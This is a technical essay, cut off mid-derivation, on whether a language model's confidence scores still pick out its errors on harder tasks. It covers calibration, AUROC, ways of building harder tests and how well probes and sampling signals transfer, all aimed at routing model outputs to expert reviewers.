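# Whether a model's confidence in its own answers stays informative on tasks harder than its training

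## What confidence must do to guide expert review

Self-assessed confidence is a language model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Supervisors want such estimates because models produce answers faster than qualified people can check them, and good estimates would help experts decide which answers to check first. In the simplest scheme, confidence-triggered review, an expert reads the outputs whose confidence falls below a threshold, and the rest are accepted unread. This scheme saves expert time only if the confidence estimates carry the right kind of information, and still carry it on tasks harder than those they were tested on.

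Mathematics recently faced an extreme shortage of expert reviewers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results from an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts addressed 372 problems, and the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count another 14 proofs that needed repairs. They put the share with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, at 42%, and add that nobody has yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. Human readers have to do the remaining checks, which could take years, according to researchers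 cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Software teams face a milder shortage, because a fleet of coding agents can multiply the patches awaiting review without adding any reviewers (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain a confidence figure in roughly four ways. The most direct is to ask the model for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for the probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a number for every option, and the researchers rescaled the numbers if they did not sum to one. Stated figures are coarse. On one test set, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models,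 which work through a problem at length before answering.

A second source is the output probability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so on a multiple-choice question one can read off the probability it gave to "B". This probability depends on an answer's wording as well as its content. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, note that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer and would split the probability between them, so they showed their models lettered options. Written reasoning causes a different problem. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will almost certainly print C next, even if the reasoning was poor. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to compare output probabilities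 with stated ones.

The third way is to put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, take $K$ samples with answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$, call the most common answer $\hat{a}$, and compute

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}],$$

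where the bracket is 1 if a sample gives the majority answer and 0 if it does not. Five samples allow only five possible scores, and every extra sample from a reasoning model costs another full run of reasoning.

Finally, one can train a predictor. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to estimate, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Newer versions use richer inputs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses the internal states of forecasting models, and *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) feeds several of the signals above into a second model, which outputs the probability that the first model's answer is right. The definitions below apply to any of these signals and assume that the model does not deliberately misreport its confidence. Which signal stays most informative when the task changes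 is a separate question.

### Calibration and discrimination

Give a model $N$ questions. Write $c_i$ for its confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence is calibrated if, for every value $p$ that the model uses,

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid c_i = p) = p,$$

so that of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Overconfidence is the difference between two averages over the whole set:

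$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} y_i.$$

Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

An average of this sort can hide errors that cancel. Calibration error, usually under the name expected calibration error or ECE, avoids that. One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $b$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

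$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Because calibration error uses the absolute value of the gap between stated confidence and the true chance of being right, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On the hardest level of a life-expectancy test that Michael and colleagues built, models stated 34.2% where the true chance was 9.6%. On the easiest level, they stated 80.5% where it was 92.0%. Both gaps raise the calibration error, but only the first kind lets wrong answers through, so it makes sense to report stated confidence and the true chance together.

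Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The standard measure has an unlovely name, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, and a simple meaning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. In symbols,

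$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0).$$

*ChainUQ* (2026) prints only the first term. The second follows the usual convention of counting a tie as half a win, and ties are common when models round to the nearest 5%. The formula uses only the order of the scores, so halving every confidence score would not change the AUROC. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) explains that calibration error treats a score as a probability of being correct, which an output probability need not be, whereas AUROC uses only the ranking.

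### Two models that are right 60% of the time

A model can have either property without the other. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. The first assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while the second assigns 95% to each correct answer and 90% to each wrong one.

| | Always says 60% | Says 95% when right, 90% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 93% |
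| Overconfidence | 0 | 33 points |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.33 or 0.39, depending on the bins |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Errors caught by reviewing the 40 least confident answers | 16 on average | 40 |
| Errors that pass unread at a threshold of 80% | 0 (experts read all 100 answers) | 40 (experts read none) |

The first model is perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing what to review, because every answer ties with every other. The second is badly overconfident and sorts its answers without a single mistake. (Its calibration error has two values because 90% lies on the edge of a bin. If the 90s and the 95s share a bin the error is 0.33, and if they fall into neighbouring bins it is 0.39. Published calibration errors depend on such choices more than their decimals suggest.)

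Some researchers prefer to measure both properties with a single number, the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between $c_i$ and $y_i$; lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second about 0.33, so the Brier score would mislead an overseer with 40 reviews available into choosing the first model, whose confidence does not help find errors.

Real models show a weaker form of the same split. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found strong discrimination alongside high calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in 2022 when they trained their predictor on trivia and tested it on arithmetic, code and story completion. It still separated the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong to a significant degree, but its probabilities no longer matched how often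 the model was right. Discrimination is far from perfect, however. Del and colleagues measured the stated confidence of three mid-sized open reasoning models, with one sample per question, and found an average AUROC of 0.74 on science and engineering subjects and 0.69 on the humanities, with law at 0.57. An AUROC of 0.74 means that when a right answer is paired at random with a wrong one, the wrong one ranks higher about a quarter of the time. Larger models may do better, but any proposal to let confidence decide what an expert reads should take values like these into account.

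### What a ranking needs and what a threshold needs

If experts have time for a fixed number of reviews, the overseer can rank the outputs by confidence and send experts the lowest-ranked ones. Only the order matters, so the confidence needs only good discrimination. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, measure the outcome by the share of wrong answers left unreviewed. With $B$ reviews and $W$ wrong answers, where $B < W$, that share is at least $1 - B/W$. On their benchmark of 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, the minimum with 144 reviews was 60%. Ranking by estimated risk left 60.5% unreviewed, so a better detector could have improved the result by almost nothing. But confidence is little guide to whether an expert can correct an error. A ranking that also weighed how serious and how fixable each error was left the same share unreviewed, but it selected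 about 102 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with 43 for the risk ranking.

The same logic applies to the steps within a long task. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) scores the steps of agents that operate websites and simulates a reviewer who corrects the few steps with the lowest confidence in each task. The simulated reviewer never makes mistakes, so the results overstate how well the method would work with real reviewers.

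A fixed threshold is more demanding. Under the rule in *LLM Performance Predictors*, the system trusts an answer if its score is at least $\tau$ and otherwise sends it to a human. The choice of $\tau$ depends on the cost of a missed error relative to the cost of a review. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a review, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds one in ten, so $\tau$ is 90%. But this holds only if answers scored at 90% are correct 90% of the time. For the second model in the table, a 90% threshold sends no answers to review.

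An overseer can get round this by not taking the confidence numbers at face value and instead choosing the threshold from answers that somebody has already marked. For the second model, a threshold of 92% works perfectly even though the calibration is terrible. Suppose that on harder tasks the model drifts to saying 97% when right and 93% when wrong. The AUROC is still 1, but a threshold of 92% now passes every error. A threshold therefore still works when the numbers are wrong in a constant way, but fails when a given number comes to mean a different accuracy on the new tasks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies a grading model that passes its doubtful verdicts to GPT-6, simulates how many marked items are needed to choose a threshold. It notes that the simulation draws every item from one pool and so leaves out distribution shift, meaning a difference between the tasks used to fit the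 rule and those on which it is applied.

The JEV figures also show that a good AUROC doesn't rule out errors at high confidence. On one benchmark, the grader gave 1,155 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more, and 24 of them (2.1%) were wrong. These confident errors, whose confidence was too high to trigger review, made up about a fifth of all the grader's errors on that benchmark.

### Why harder tasks are the critical case

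Harder tasks make expert review less effective in two ways. The first is that the model can make more errors than experts have time to read. Suppose experts can read 100 of 1,000 outputs, and the model's confidence ranks every wrong answer below every right one. At 95% accuracy there are 50 errors, and experts who start with the least confident answers catch all of them. At 60% accuracy there are 400 errors, and the same ranking still leaves 300 of them unread.

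Second, experts get worse at recognising the errors they do read. If they spot only half, the 300 becomes 350. The field calls this problem *scalable oversight*, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most skills relevant to the task. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists it among the fundamental limits of training on human judgements, because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that better-trained judges and better review interfaces will probably not be enough.

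OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports on ten research-level problems that the company gave to an internal model, in fields where "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". In February 2026, the company at first thought the model's proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes mistakes that reviewers can easily miss, such as citing a known result as stronger than it is or making a crucial slip deep inside a tedious calculation. If a reviewer misses such a mistake and the model's confidence is also high, the error is a joint miss, because neither the review nor the confidence flags it.

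One can put the question as a test. Take a model and a confidence signal, and measure AUROC and calibration on familiar tasks. Then give the model harder tasks for which someone holds an answer key, the trusted answers against which to score it. Within each level of difficulty, does the AUROC stay close to its old value and clearly above 0.5? And are answers at a given confidence still right as often as before, that is, does

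$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p,\ \text{harder tasks}) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p,\ \text{familiar tasks})$$

hold at the confidence levels where the threshold has to work?

AUROC needs to be measured within each difficulty level because a respectable overall figure can hide a failure on hard questions. A model could report 90% confidence on every easy question and 50% on every hard one, and be right exactly that often. Its AUROC over an equal mix of the two would be 0.74, but among the hard questions alone it would be 0.5, because its confidence separates hard questions from easy ones without showing which hard answers are wrong. An overseer reviewing only hard questions would gain nothing from these confidence scores, and a calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem, since calibration is perfect at both levels. If AUROC within each level holds up but calibration fails, experts can still start with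 the least confident answers and work up, but somebody has to reset the confidence threshold using marked answers to hard questions.

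## Building a test that is harder than the training tasks

A test of confidence on hard tasks needs questions that are harder than the training tasks in a specific way. They may involve an unfamiliar subject or format, take more steps, or be beyond the ability of the model or of whoever marks the answers. Each of these can make confidence less informative in a different way, and a test that changes all of them at once can't show which one was responsible.

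### Four ways for a task to be harder

An unfamiliar subject or format is mainly a problem for confidence methods fitted to examples. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), researchers fitted probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal states) to separate correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. On another dataset, HaluEval, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A probe fitted on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, which shows that the internal states still carried the information needed to separate the two.

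Extra steps create a different problem, because errors accumulate. Suppose each step of a calculation is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A three-step answer is right 86% of the time and a ten-step answer 60% of the time. If the model's confidence reflects only the last step, it stays at 95% for both, and overconfidence grows from 9 percentage points to 35.

When a task lies beyond the model's ability, accuracy approaches zero, so overconfidence nearly equals mean confidence. But a model can also fail a problem it is able to solve because it runs out of tokens for reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave two small models fresh attempts at mathematics problems with budgets rising from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. On the problems that needed real work, Ministral-3's solve rate rose from 0% to 79%, while Gemma-4's stayed at 10–12%. A test should therefore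 fix the token budget, since a larger budget can make a hard problem easy.

Finally, a task can be too hard for the evaluator to grade reliably, which distorts the measurement even if the model's confidence doesn't change. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that experts correctly answer at most 72% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. If 28% of the answers in an answer key were wrong, a model that was always right and always certain would appear 28 points overconfident. Tests without an answer key need separate methods.

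These kinds of difficulty are hard to separate in practice. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) came close to changing one thing at a time by posing the same programming problems in Python, C++ and Java. But the share of Qwen3-Coder's programs that passed their tests fell from 42% in Python to 24% in C++, so the change of format also made some problems too hard for the model.

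### Choosing a measure of difficulty

Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of hardness on science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Six were based on human notions of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how poorly smaller models predicted the answer. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure, so each captured some aspect of difficulty. But the correlations between the measures were fairly low, so the hardest questions differed from one measure to another.

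A larger study confirmed the disagreement. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six test sets and fitted a formula from educational testing. If model $j$ has ability $\theta_j$ and question $i$ has difficulty $\beta_i$, then

$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

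A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The researchers sorted each test set into ten equal bins by difficulty, $\beta_i$, and newer models not used in the fitting also did worse as the bins got harder. Human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with these scores. The number of reasoning steps correlated with $\beta_i$ at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another.

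*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) uses a simpler model-based measure of difficulty, the share of reference models that get a question wrong. This share depends on which models are in the reference group, and a question that most small models get wrong may be easy for a current model.

I would not expect any one measure to settle the matter.

 

An overseer needs a human measure of difficulty to tell which tasks people can still mark, and a model-based one to tell where the model struggles, so a careful test reports results under both. The tester has to choose the measures before seeing the confidence scores, because with seven weakly related measures available, they could otherwise pick the one that makes those scores look best. Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, which includes a test with four levels of difficulty, and Bulut wrote down each decision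 rule before seeing the outcomes it applied to. The tested model's own confidence is also a bad measure of difficulty, because sorting by it leaves little variation in confidence within each level, which pushes the AUROC there towards 0.5.

### What easy training data did for accuracy

Hase and colleagues wanted to know whether people could train models for hard tasks using only easy examples, which people can label reliably. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and after none:

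$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{None}}{\text{Hard} - \text{None}}.$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gain from hard ones. For Llama-2-70b, then a strong open model, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100%. They recovered less when the difference in difficulty was larger. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

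Kordi and colleagues dispute the optimistic reading. They fine-tuned models on one of their ten bins at a time and found gains mostly at similar levels of difficulty. When training and test difficulty were far apart, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse. They argue that this was hard to see with human measures of difficulty and broad "easy" and "hard" groups, because the two groups overlap in what models find difficult. But the studies also used different training methods. Hase and colleagues mostly put about ten examples in the prompt, which can draw out knowledge the model already has, while Kordi and colleagues retrained all of the model's parameters.

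Neither result shows that a model's confidence stays informative on harder tasks. The model in the example above could recover 80% of the gap and still give 90% confidence for every answer, which would make its AUROC 0.5.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, came closer to testing confidence. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 of a set of competition problems to score how likely a solution or a step is to be correct, then used the scores to choose among solutions to problems at all five levels. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% accuracy, while majority votes over 256 solutions reached at most 46.4%. The scores helped on hard problems, but the accuracy of a vote is a poor measure of how well scores rank answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example in which four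 solutions share a wrong answer and score 1 each, while the only correct solution scores 2. The scores rank the correct solution first, but the wrong answer still wins a vote weighted by score, 4 to 2.

Later experiments on confidence have changed the subject or the type of task instead of increasing difficulty along a graded scale. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state confidence on mathematics and tested them on GPQA and trivia, where calibration error was lower than with the best competing method but calibration was still imperfect. *No Answer Needed* (2025) went from trivia to school mathematics and found that none of its predictors worked well for identifying which problems a model would solve. Both results are relevant to unfamiliar tasks, but neither shows what happens when the subject stays the same and the questions get harder.

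### Fitting on easy levels and testing on hard ones

A tester fits everything adjustable (the predictor, the threshold and any correction to the stated confidence) on the easier levels and doesn't use the harder levels until the final test. Campos and colleagues followed this rule when testing across programming languages and benchmarks. They chose which layer of the model to read using only familiar data, and they split the data by problem so that no problem appeared in one language for training and in another for testing.

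Fitting a second copy of the method on separate hard questions also helps explain a poor result. If the easy-fitted version does badly and the hard-fitted version does well, the method failed to transfer. If both do badly, the signal may hold little information about hard answers. One can adapt the supervision gap to measure transfer, using AUROC on the hard test questions in place of accuracy and an unfitted signal, such as output probability, as the baseline. Campos and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate this for a change of programming language, in a task where the model judged whether its own program was correct. For Qwen3-Coder, output probability had an AUROC of 0.64, a probe fitted on another language 0.67 and a probe fitted on the same language 0.76. The transferred probe recovered about a fifth of the gap between output probability and the same-language probe. For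 gpt-oss-20b, it recovered a little over half.

Every metric should then appear separately for each difficulty level, along with the number of right and wrong answers used to compute it. Very hard levels can produce too few right answers to support a conclusion. With 200 questions and 5% accuracy, only ten answers are right, and the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.7 is roughly 0.5 to 0.9 by a standard approximation.

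### When confidence only recognises hard questions

The gap between pooled and within-level AUROC can grow as a test covers a wider range of difficulty. Bulut gives a formula that shows why. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which both come from the same group, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

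Bulut groups answers by problem, but the formula works equally well when they are grouped by level of difficulty. The middle column below shows the calculation for the earlier example of a model whose confidence varies only between levels, with 100 questions at each level. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with both accuracy and confidence on the hard questions lowered to 10%.

| | 90% right on easy, 50% on hard | 90% right on easy, 10% on hard |
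|---|---|---|
| Pairs of one right and one wrong answer | 8,400 | 10,000 |
| Pairs within a level | 3,400 | 1,800 |
| AUROC within each level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC between levels | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Making the hard questions harder raises the pooled AUROC from 0.74 to 0.90, even though confidence is no better than chance at identifying errors within either difficulty level.

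Real signals show the same pattern when researchers hold difficulty fixed by comparing several answers to the same question. Bulut reconstructed an experiment in which a probe read a model's internal states after four tokens of reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. On a separate collection of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the results of the model's other attempts at the same problem reached an AUROC of 0.873. Campos and colleagues found pooled AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 for program correctness in a new programming language, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 within problems.

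Confidence can still be useful for review despite these results. An overseer usually has one answer to each of many questions, and it helps to know which questions the model tends to fail, even among hard ones. The relevant comparison is between different questions of similar difficulty, which is less strict than comparing answers to the same question. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) made this comparison using only pairs of attempts whose questions had identical difficulty scores. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. This is good evidence that stated confidence can reflect more than question difficulty, although an average over benchmarks doesn't show whether that is true at the hardest level.

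A tester with only one answer per question can also build a predictor from the question alone and check whether adding confidence improves it. Bulut's predictor used the official difficulty level, the topic, simple text features and the model's identity. Its AUROC was 0.83. Adding signals from early in the model's reasoning raised it to 0.85, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Tasks with many steps need another control, because confidence may drift as a task goes on. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore compares confidence only between attempts that have reached the same step of the same task.

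### Questions chosen because models failed them

An easy way to make a hard test is to keep the questions that existing models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, screened submissions this way. But this screening can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence for each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A test-maker then keeps only the 200 questions that a second model fails. The first model got 80 of these right and 120 wrong. Its accuracy on them is therefore 40%, but its stated confidence is still 80%, so it is 40 points overconfident. On the 800 discarded questions, it is right 90% of the time and looks 10 points underconfident.

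The distortion comes entirely from errors that the two models share. If the second model had failed 200 questions at random, the first would have been right on about 160 of them and would have stayed calibrated. AUROC is less sensitive to the screening. If the screening depends only on whether the first model was right, the confidence scores of its right and wrong answers keep the same distributions, so the AUROC stays the same on average. It can fall if both models fail the same misleading questions and the first model is especially confident on those.

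Difficulty levels based on other models' failures carry a milder form of this bias, so there is reason to check calibration on levels set by human measures too. In *GRACE* (2025), a calibration benchmark, expert writers composed questions to challenge models, and editors made sure the questions were well posed. The editing makes it less likely that errors come from ambiguous questions, but it can't remove a bias that comes from weaknesses the models share.

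The most extreme way to build a harder test is to keep only questions that the tested model gets wrong. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) measured calibration error on questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on such a set is zero, so calibration error equals mean confidence. From low to high reasoning, mean confidence rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. More reasoning made the models more confident in answers that stayed wrong, but the comparison leaves out every question on which more reasoning corrected the answer.

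A test-maker who needs to screen questions can also test a random sample of the discarded ones and weight the selected and discarded groups by their original sizes. In the example, 20% of the questions show 40 points of overconfidence and 80% show 10 points of underconfidence, so the weighted average is zero. Weighting would be wrong if the model will only receive tasks that a cheaper model has failed, because the selected questions alone would then resemble its work.

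Questions can also drop out after the model has answered. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) could score only answers with a usable number, which excluded refusals and phrases such as "moderately confident". If a model hedges more when it is unsure, the remaining answers overstate its average confidence. Hard questions may well prompt more hedging, so the share of unusable answers should be reported with the other figures for each difficulty level.

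## Choosing a confidence signal that survives the shift

Once a graded test exists, the overseer has to choose which confidence signal to rely on. A signal can fail on new tasks because it was fitted to the old ones, or because the information it is based on is less useful there. Output probabilities and agreement among samples need little or no fitting, while trained predictors need a lot. Stated confidence also needs a lot when developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for stating confidence that matches its results.

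### The P(IK) experiment

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of how well a fitted signal transfers. Their predictor estimated P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, the model wrote 30 answers. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times labeled "know" and 10 times labeled "don't know". The researchers then trained the whole model, including the output added to estimate P(IK), on these labels.

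They tested the trivia-trained predictor on arithmetic, Python functions, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a story-completion test (LAMBADA). For comparison, they trained another predictor on all of these tasks except GSM8K. The AUROC here measures how often the predictor ranks a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier score, trained on all but GSM8K |
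|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

The ranking was even better on arithmetic than on trivia, perhaps because it is often easy to see how hard a sum is. The predictor did worst on story completion, where it gave low estimates for nearly every question. Its Brier score there was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always predicting 50%.

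Broader training helped even on GSM8K, which neither predictor had trained on. But the trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident there, while the broadly trained one was overconfident, so a correction that improved one predictor's calibration would have made the other's worse.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflected what a particular model knew or only how hard a question was for models in general. They took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only model B got right. Model B averaged 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on the others. Each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points, which suggests that the predictor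 relied heavily on general signs of difficulty. If those signs differ between trivia and code, that would explain much of the lost discrimination.

The predictor did respond to some kinds of information it had not been trained to use. Putting the relevant Wikipedia article before an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame raised its estimate from 18% to 78%. Hints for solving a GSM8K problem also raised its estimates, although wrong hints raised them somewhat too.

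### Internal states and output probabilities

A probe of a model's internal states can learn any feature that correlates with correctness in its training examples, such as topic or coding style, and it stops working when that correlation disappears. Campos and colleagues found large losses of this kind when they moved probes between LiveCodeBench, which contains competition programming puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical programming tasks that use software libraries. The probes predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's yes-or-no verdict on its own program was right. On BigCodeBench, a probe fitted to the same benchmark had an AUROC of 0.64, while one fitted to LiveCodeBench had 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. In the other direction, AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.52.

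The probability that the model gave to its verdict hardly changed in the same comparison, and it did not change when the programming language did. This stability comes partly from the design of the test. The researchers fitted only a temperature for this signal, a single number that rescales the probabilities, and scored both versions on the same programs, so the results could hardly have differed. Between benchmarks, the signal's performance did differ, with an AUROC of 0.67 on LiveCodeBench and only about 0.55 on BigCodeBench. A signal with almost nothing fitted can't lose much in transfer, but it can still perform poorly on the new tasks.

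When the signals were used to predict whether the program itself was correct, rather than whether the verdict was, their ranking depended on where the probe was fitted. On LiveCodeBench, output probability scored 0.82. A probe fitted on LiveCodeBench scored 0.84, but one fitted on BigCodeBench scored 0.70. Someone who compared the signals only on the kind of tasks the probe was fitted on would have picked the probe.

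Campos and colleagues also tried to make probes more robust. They searched for a small part of the model's internal state that controls its verdict, by copying that part from one program's run into another's and checking whether the verdict changed to match. A probe that read only this part, which had six dimensions, lost about 0.03 of AUROC on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts when the programming language changed, while an ordinary probe lost 0.09. But the method had no significant advantage on gpt-oss-20b, and for Qwen3-Coder it also fell below chance when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench.

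*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) reports more favorable results for internal states. It claims that scores from a model's internal layers improve on output-based and sampling-based scores, most clearly when the subject changes. But it uses these scores for conformal prediction, which aims to meet a chosen error rate, and the reported gains are in the trade-off between meeting that rate and giving useful answers. These gains don't show that internal states would rank individual errors better in the code experiments.

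### When the model itself was fitted to the old tasks

Output probabilities are less stable when developers have fine-tuned the model on a narrow kind of text. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to pick out the people, organisations and places in a sentence, using about 1,000 sentences from company filings with the US securities regulator. They tested the models on roughly 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and general tweets.

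The two models were BERT, an encoder that labels each word of a sentence, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model that writes a list of the entities it finds. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect extractions, averaged over three training runs.

| Signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: probability of its labels | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Generative model: probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
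| Generative model: probability of the entity's own words | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Generative model: agreement among five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The encoder had the best signal on filings and the worst on both of the other sources. For the generative model, the probability of the whole output also became a much worse signal, and Zheng and colleagues offer a likely reason. The model writes its list in a fixed format full of brackets, quotation marks and labels. Once it has learned the format, it gives these parts a probability near 1 whatever the text is about, and they outweigh the few words that could be wrong. On tweets, the average probability stayed above 0.9 even for wrong extractions. The span signal avoids this problem because it uses only the probabilities of the words in the entity.

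The encoder's calibration improved even as its discrimination worsened, with calibration error falling from 0.10 on filings to 0.07 on both news and tweets. The share of its extractions that were right fell from 67% on filings to 39% on news. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so on news it must have been between about 32% and 46%. The encoder's mean confidence had therefore dropped by roughly the right amount, but the encoder had lost most of its ability to separate right extractions from wrong ones. Anyone tracking only calibration error would have missed that loss and concluded that the encoder's confidence had improved.

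These models are very small, and the three sources differ in topic, period and annotation as well as style. In a single training run of a model three times the size, the span signal lost its advantage on tweets. Its AUROC fell from 0.819 on filings to 0.638 on tweets, while that of whole-output probability fell from 0.764 to 0.637. The case for reading only the words that matter therefore depends more on the explanation for why it should help than on the size of the gain.

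### Agreement and repeated mistakes

Agreement among samples seems to be the most robust signal in the financial study. Its AUROC barely changed, and its calibration error stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 on all three sources, while the span signal's was 0.36 or more. But on news and tweets, accuracy fell in the group with the highest agreement. Zheng and colleagues found that the model kept labelling prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples, so a review rule based on agreement would have accepted those errors without anyone reading them.

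Agreement measures how much a model's answers vary between samples. It can reveal a guess, because guesses tend to differ from one sample to the next, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this limitation on trivia and science questions, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, a signal based on how much the samples differed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

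One can work out why the result is around or below chance. Suppose a share $t$ of the correct answers also have perfect agreement. A self-consistent error ties with those answers and outranks all the others, so

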